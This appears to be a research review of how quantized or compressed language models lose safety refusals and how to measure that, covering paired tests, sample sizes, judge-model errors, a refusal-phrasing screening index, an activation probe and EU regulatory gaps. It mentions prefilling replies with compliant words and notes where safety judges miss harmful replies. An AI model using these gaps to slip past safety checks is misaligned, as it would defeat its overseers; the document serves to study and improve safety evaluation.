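If compression halves the probability of one token and doubles that of another, perplexity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changed the log-probabilities on encyclopedia text much as random noise centred on zero would. They recommend also reporting KL divergence, the measure that distillation minimises, in which changes at different tokens can't cancel out. On MMLU, it ranked the compressed models in almost the same order as flips did (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right). But if the test text contains no harmful requests, a low divergence is no evidence about refusals.

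### A changed answer is not yet a lost safeguard

Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that a copy behaves differently. The 8-bit builds in Kaya's study show that individual answers can change while the overall share of harmful replies stays nearly the same. These builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as their originals, but when Kaya began each reply with a few compliant words, most of the continuations differed in wording from the original's. The judge's label, harmful or not, changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. The overall share of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points in any model, which was not significant.

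Running the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B again produced identical text, so the software didn't cause the changes. Kaya attributes them to cases where the model is almost equally likely to comply or refuse, so a tiny disturbance can change an early word and therefore the rest of the reply.

In this test, the labels on the replies of the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B differed from the original's on 104 of 562 prompts. Of these, 52 changed from harmless to harmful and 52 from harmful to harmless, so the total number of harmful replies stayed the same. Anyone who counted only the new harmful replies, as Li and colleagues' "safety erosion" does, would conclude that quantization had damaged the model.

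### A paired comparison

A fairer test is to give the original and the copy the same harmful requests, in the same format and with the same settings, and count the label changes in each direction. Kaya runs the same test on an 8-bit copy to show how many labels change when the model has hardly changed.

An 8-bit copy is an imperfect baseline because it also contains rounding errors. One 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 2.8 percentage points less often than its original, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When software gives different answers from one run to the next, the original can serve as its own baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the program, switching programs or changing how many requests it processes together.

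The comparison also needs harmless requests, including some that look harmful. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused 19.6% of the safe requests in XSTest, compared with 26.0% for the original. This difference was not significant after correction either, but it suggests that the copy's extra harmful replies may reflect a greater tendency to comply with requests in general.

The next table shows how the judge labelled Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the 562 harmful requests, before and after 4-bit quantization.

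| | Copy's reply harmful | Copy's reply safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original's reply harmful | 68 | 33 |
| Original's reply safe | 68 | 393 |

The original gave 101 harmful replies (18.0%) and the copy 136 (24.2%). Quantization turned 68 safe replies harmful and 33 harmful ones safe, so the shift is

$$\frac{68 - 33}{562} = \frac{35}{562} = 6.2 \text{ points}.$$

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 461 prompts where the label stayed the same. It asks how often chance alone would split the other 101 at least as unevenly as 68 to 33 if each were equally likely to go either way:

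$$p = 2\sum_{k=68}^{101} \binom{101}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{101} \approx 0.0006 .$$

Kaya tested three models, so the corrected value is three times as large, at 0.0019. That is still strong evidence of a real shift.

### How many prompts a test needs

Smaller shifts take many more prompts to detect. If $c$ is the share of prompts whose label changes and $\delta$ is the true shift, the number of prompts that gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level is roughly

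$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,c}{\delta^2} .$$

Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits changed 18% of its labels. At that rate, detecting a 2-point shift would take about $7.85 \times 0.18 / 0.02^2$, or 3,500 prompts, if the original and the copy are tested on the same prompts. For Qwen3-4B, where only 8% of labels changed, it would take about 1,600. Testing the original and the copy on separate sets of prompts would take around 6,000 for each model at Qwen2.5-3B's rates.

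A test with 100 prompts, in which 18% of labels change, would reliably detect only shifts of about 12 percentage points or more. Li and colleagues and König and colleagues each used 100 harmful requests, and a finding of no change in tests of that size does not rule out a shift of several points.

Showing that a copy has not changed requires a different statistical test. Kaya calls a copy equivalent to its original only if the 90% interval for the shift lies between −5 and +5 points. In the test with compliant openings, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B met this criterion by the judge's labels, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. Kaya's own labels gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to establish equivalence.

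### Errors by the judge

The judge, a language model, missed many harmful replies. It labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the 562 requests harmful, compared with 38.3% under Kaya's own labels, weighted to represent all 562. Kaya agreed with 86–92% of the judge's "harmful" labels for this model, so few were false positives. The judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the length limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it, so the limit probably explains many of the misses.

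If a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, and both shares are the same for the original and the copy, then

$$\text{measured shift} = (s - f) \times \text{true shift}.$$

Kaya's figures imply that $s$ is about 0.49 and $f$ about 0.04. The measured 6.2 points would then mean a true shift of about 14 points. Kaya's own labels gave 19.4 points, but with a very wide interval, because Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed but only 50 of the other 461, so one of those 50 pairs can represent as many as 16 prompts.

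If a test misses cases equally often in the original model and the compressed copy, it makes a real change look smaller but can't create a false one. A test whose errors differ between the two models can create one. For example, a phrase-matching test may count a copy as compliant because it refuses in new words. The judges in Kadadekar's study also differed, with Claude stricter than Gemma about harmful content wrapped in disclaimers. They agreed on 91.1% of the labels for plain harmful requests but only 73.8% for truthfulness.

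Using another judge and some human labels reduces this risk. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 11.0 points when measured with Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. In all three sets of labels, Qwen2.5-3B was the only one of the three models with a clear shift in this test. Kaya labelled the replies without knowing which model had written each one, a precaution worth copying. But Kaya was the only human labeller, so nobody has measured how much another person would disagree.

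### Screening builds by how they refuse

Kadadekar proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index as a quick way to decide which builds need a safety test. Builds that lose refusals also tend to lose their stock phrasing, and the refusals that remain become longer and more varied. The index combines the changes in four quantities:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
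- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, measured by entropy
- the average length of a refusal in tokens.

For each quantity, the program takes the size of the difference between the copy and its original and rescales it to a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1. It then adds the four together:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i .$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger for quantities whose changes correlated more strongly with lost refusals in Kadadekar's data. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

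The index flagged all ten builds that Kadadekar had classed as hidden-danger or near-hidden-danger, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. The best single quantity, the variety of openings, flagged nine of the ten. With only ten cases, the index's true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

Kadadekar also chose the weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds. The result held up when Kadadekar recalculated the weights without each build in turn, but the four quantities and the cutoffs stayed the same. Kadadekar tried an outside test but found no public dataset with the full refusals of several compressed copies of one model. The nearest substitute compared two different models, one of which had refused nothing, so their refusals could not be compared.

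Testing every build that uses AWQ, GPTQ or one of the two lowest GGUF settings is a much simpler rule than the index and does about as well on these builds. It would catch all ten dangerous builds by testing 23 of the 45, while the index flags 22.

The index also saves little work. Computing it requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those can count the refusals directly. Generating all the replies for Kadadekar's safety tests took about 35 GPU-hours, or roughly 40 minutes for each combination of model and format. Relabelling 11,470 of them with Claude cost about $25. Kadadekar doesn't offer the index as a substitute for safety tests, and advises recalibrating it before using it on other models or software.

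### Reading danger recognition before the reply

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) presents JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), a method that doesn't require generating replies. At each layer, it translates the model's activations just before the reply into a ranked list of words and counts how many of the top 100 belong to a fixed vocabulary of words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". The main score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more of these words than a random harmless request that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 means the model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request.

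Quantizing six models to 8 bits changed this score by at most about 0.01. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 0.895 to 0.854, but its share of harmful replies fell slightly too, from 20.4% to 18.8%. Two larger Qwen3 models did worse at 4 bits on a combined score that also counts words associated with compliance, but they didn't give more harmful replies. Prosvirnin and colleagues see such declines as an early warning, but they could equally be false alarms.

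The method is more useful once another test has found a failure, because it can help show whether the copy no longer recognises harm or recognises it but complies anyway. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their screen doesn't certify a model as safe.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts led the writing of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In a statement on the web page *AI Act Documents*, they call the Code a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act and say this chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. The chapter is therefore unlikely to apply to most of the small models in these experiments.

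None of the chapter's commitments and measures mentions quantization, pruning or distillation. Some general rules could still cover a compressed version that a developer releases itself. The developer must tell the EU's AI Office which versions of a model it makes available and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also repeat its full risk assessment if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities. If the developer made that change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

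A developer who tests only a copy's capabilities may never have such grounds, because those tests wouldn't detect a loss of refusals. The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life, but developers choose these points and needn't include compression. Outside evaluators get access to the most capable version of a model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, neither of which would normally be a compressed copy.

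According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one of the criteria is comparable benchmark performance. A developer who used this exemption for a compressed copy would be relying partly on benchmark scores, which can hold steady even when the model's refusals change.

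The commitments apply only to developers who sign the Code, so they do not bind someone else who downloads a model, quantizes it and uploads the result. But signatories must monitor their own models after release. The suggested methods include collecting user feedback and watching software repositories, which could reveal a faulty copy made by someone else.
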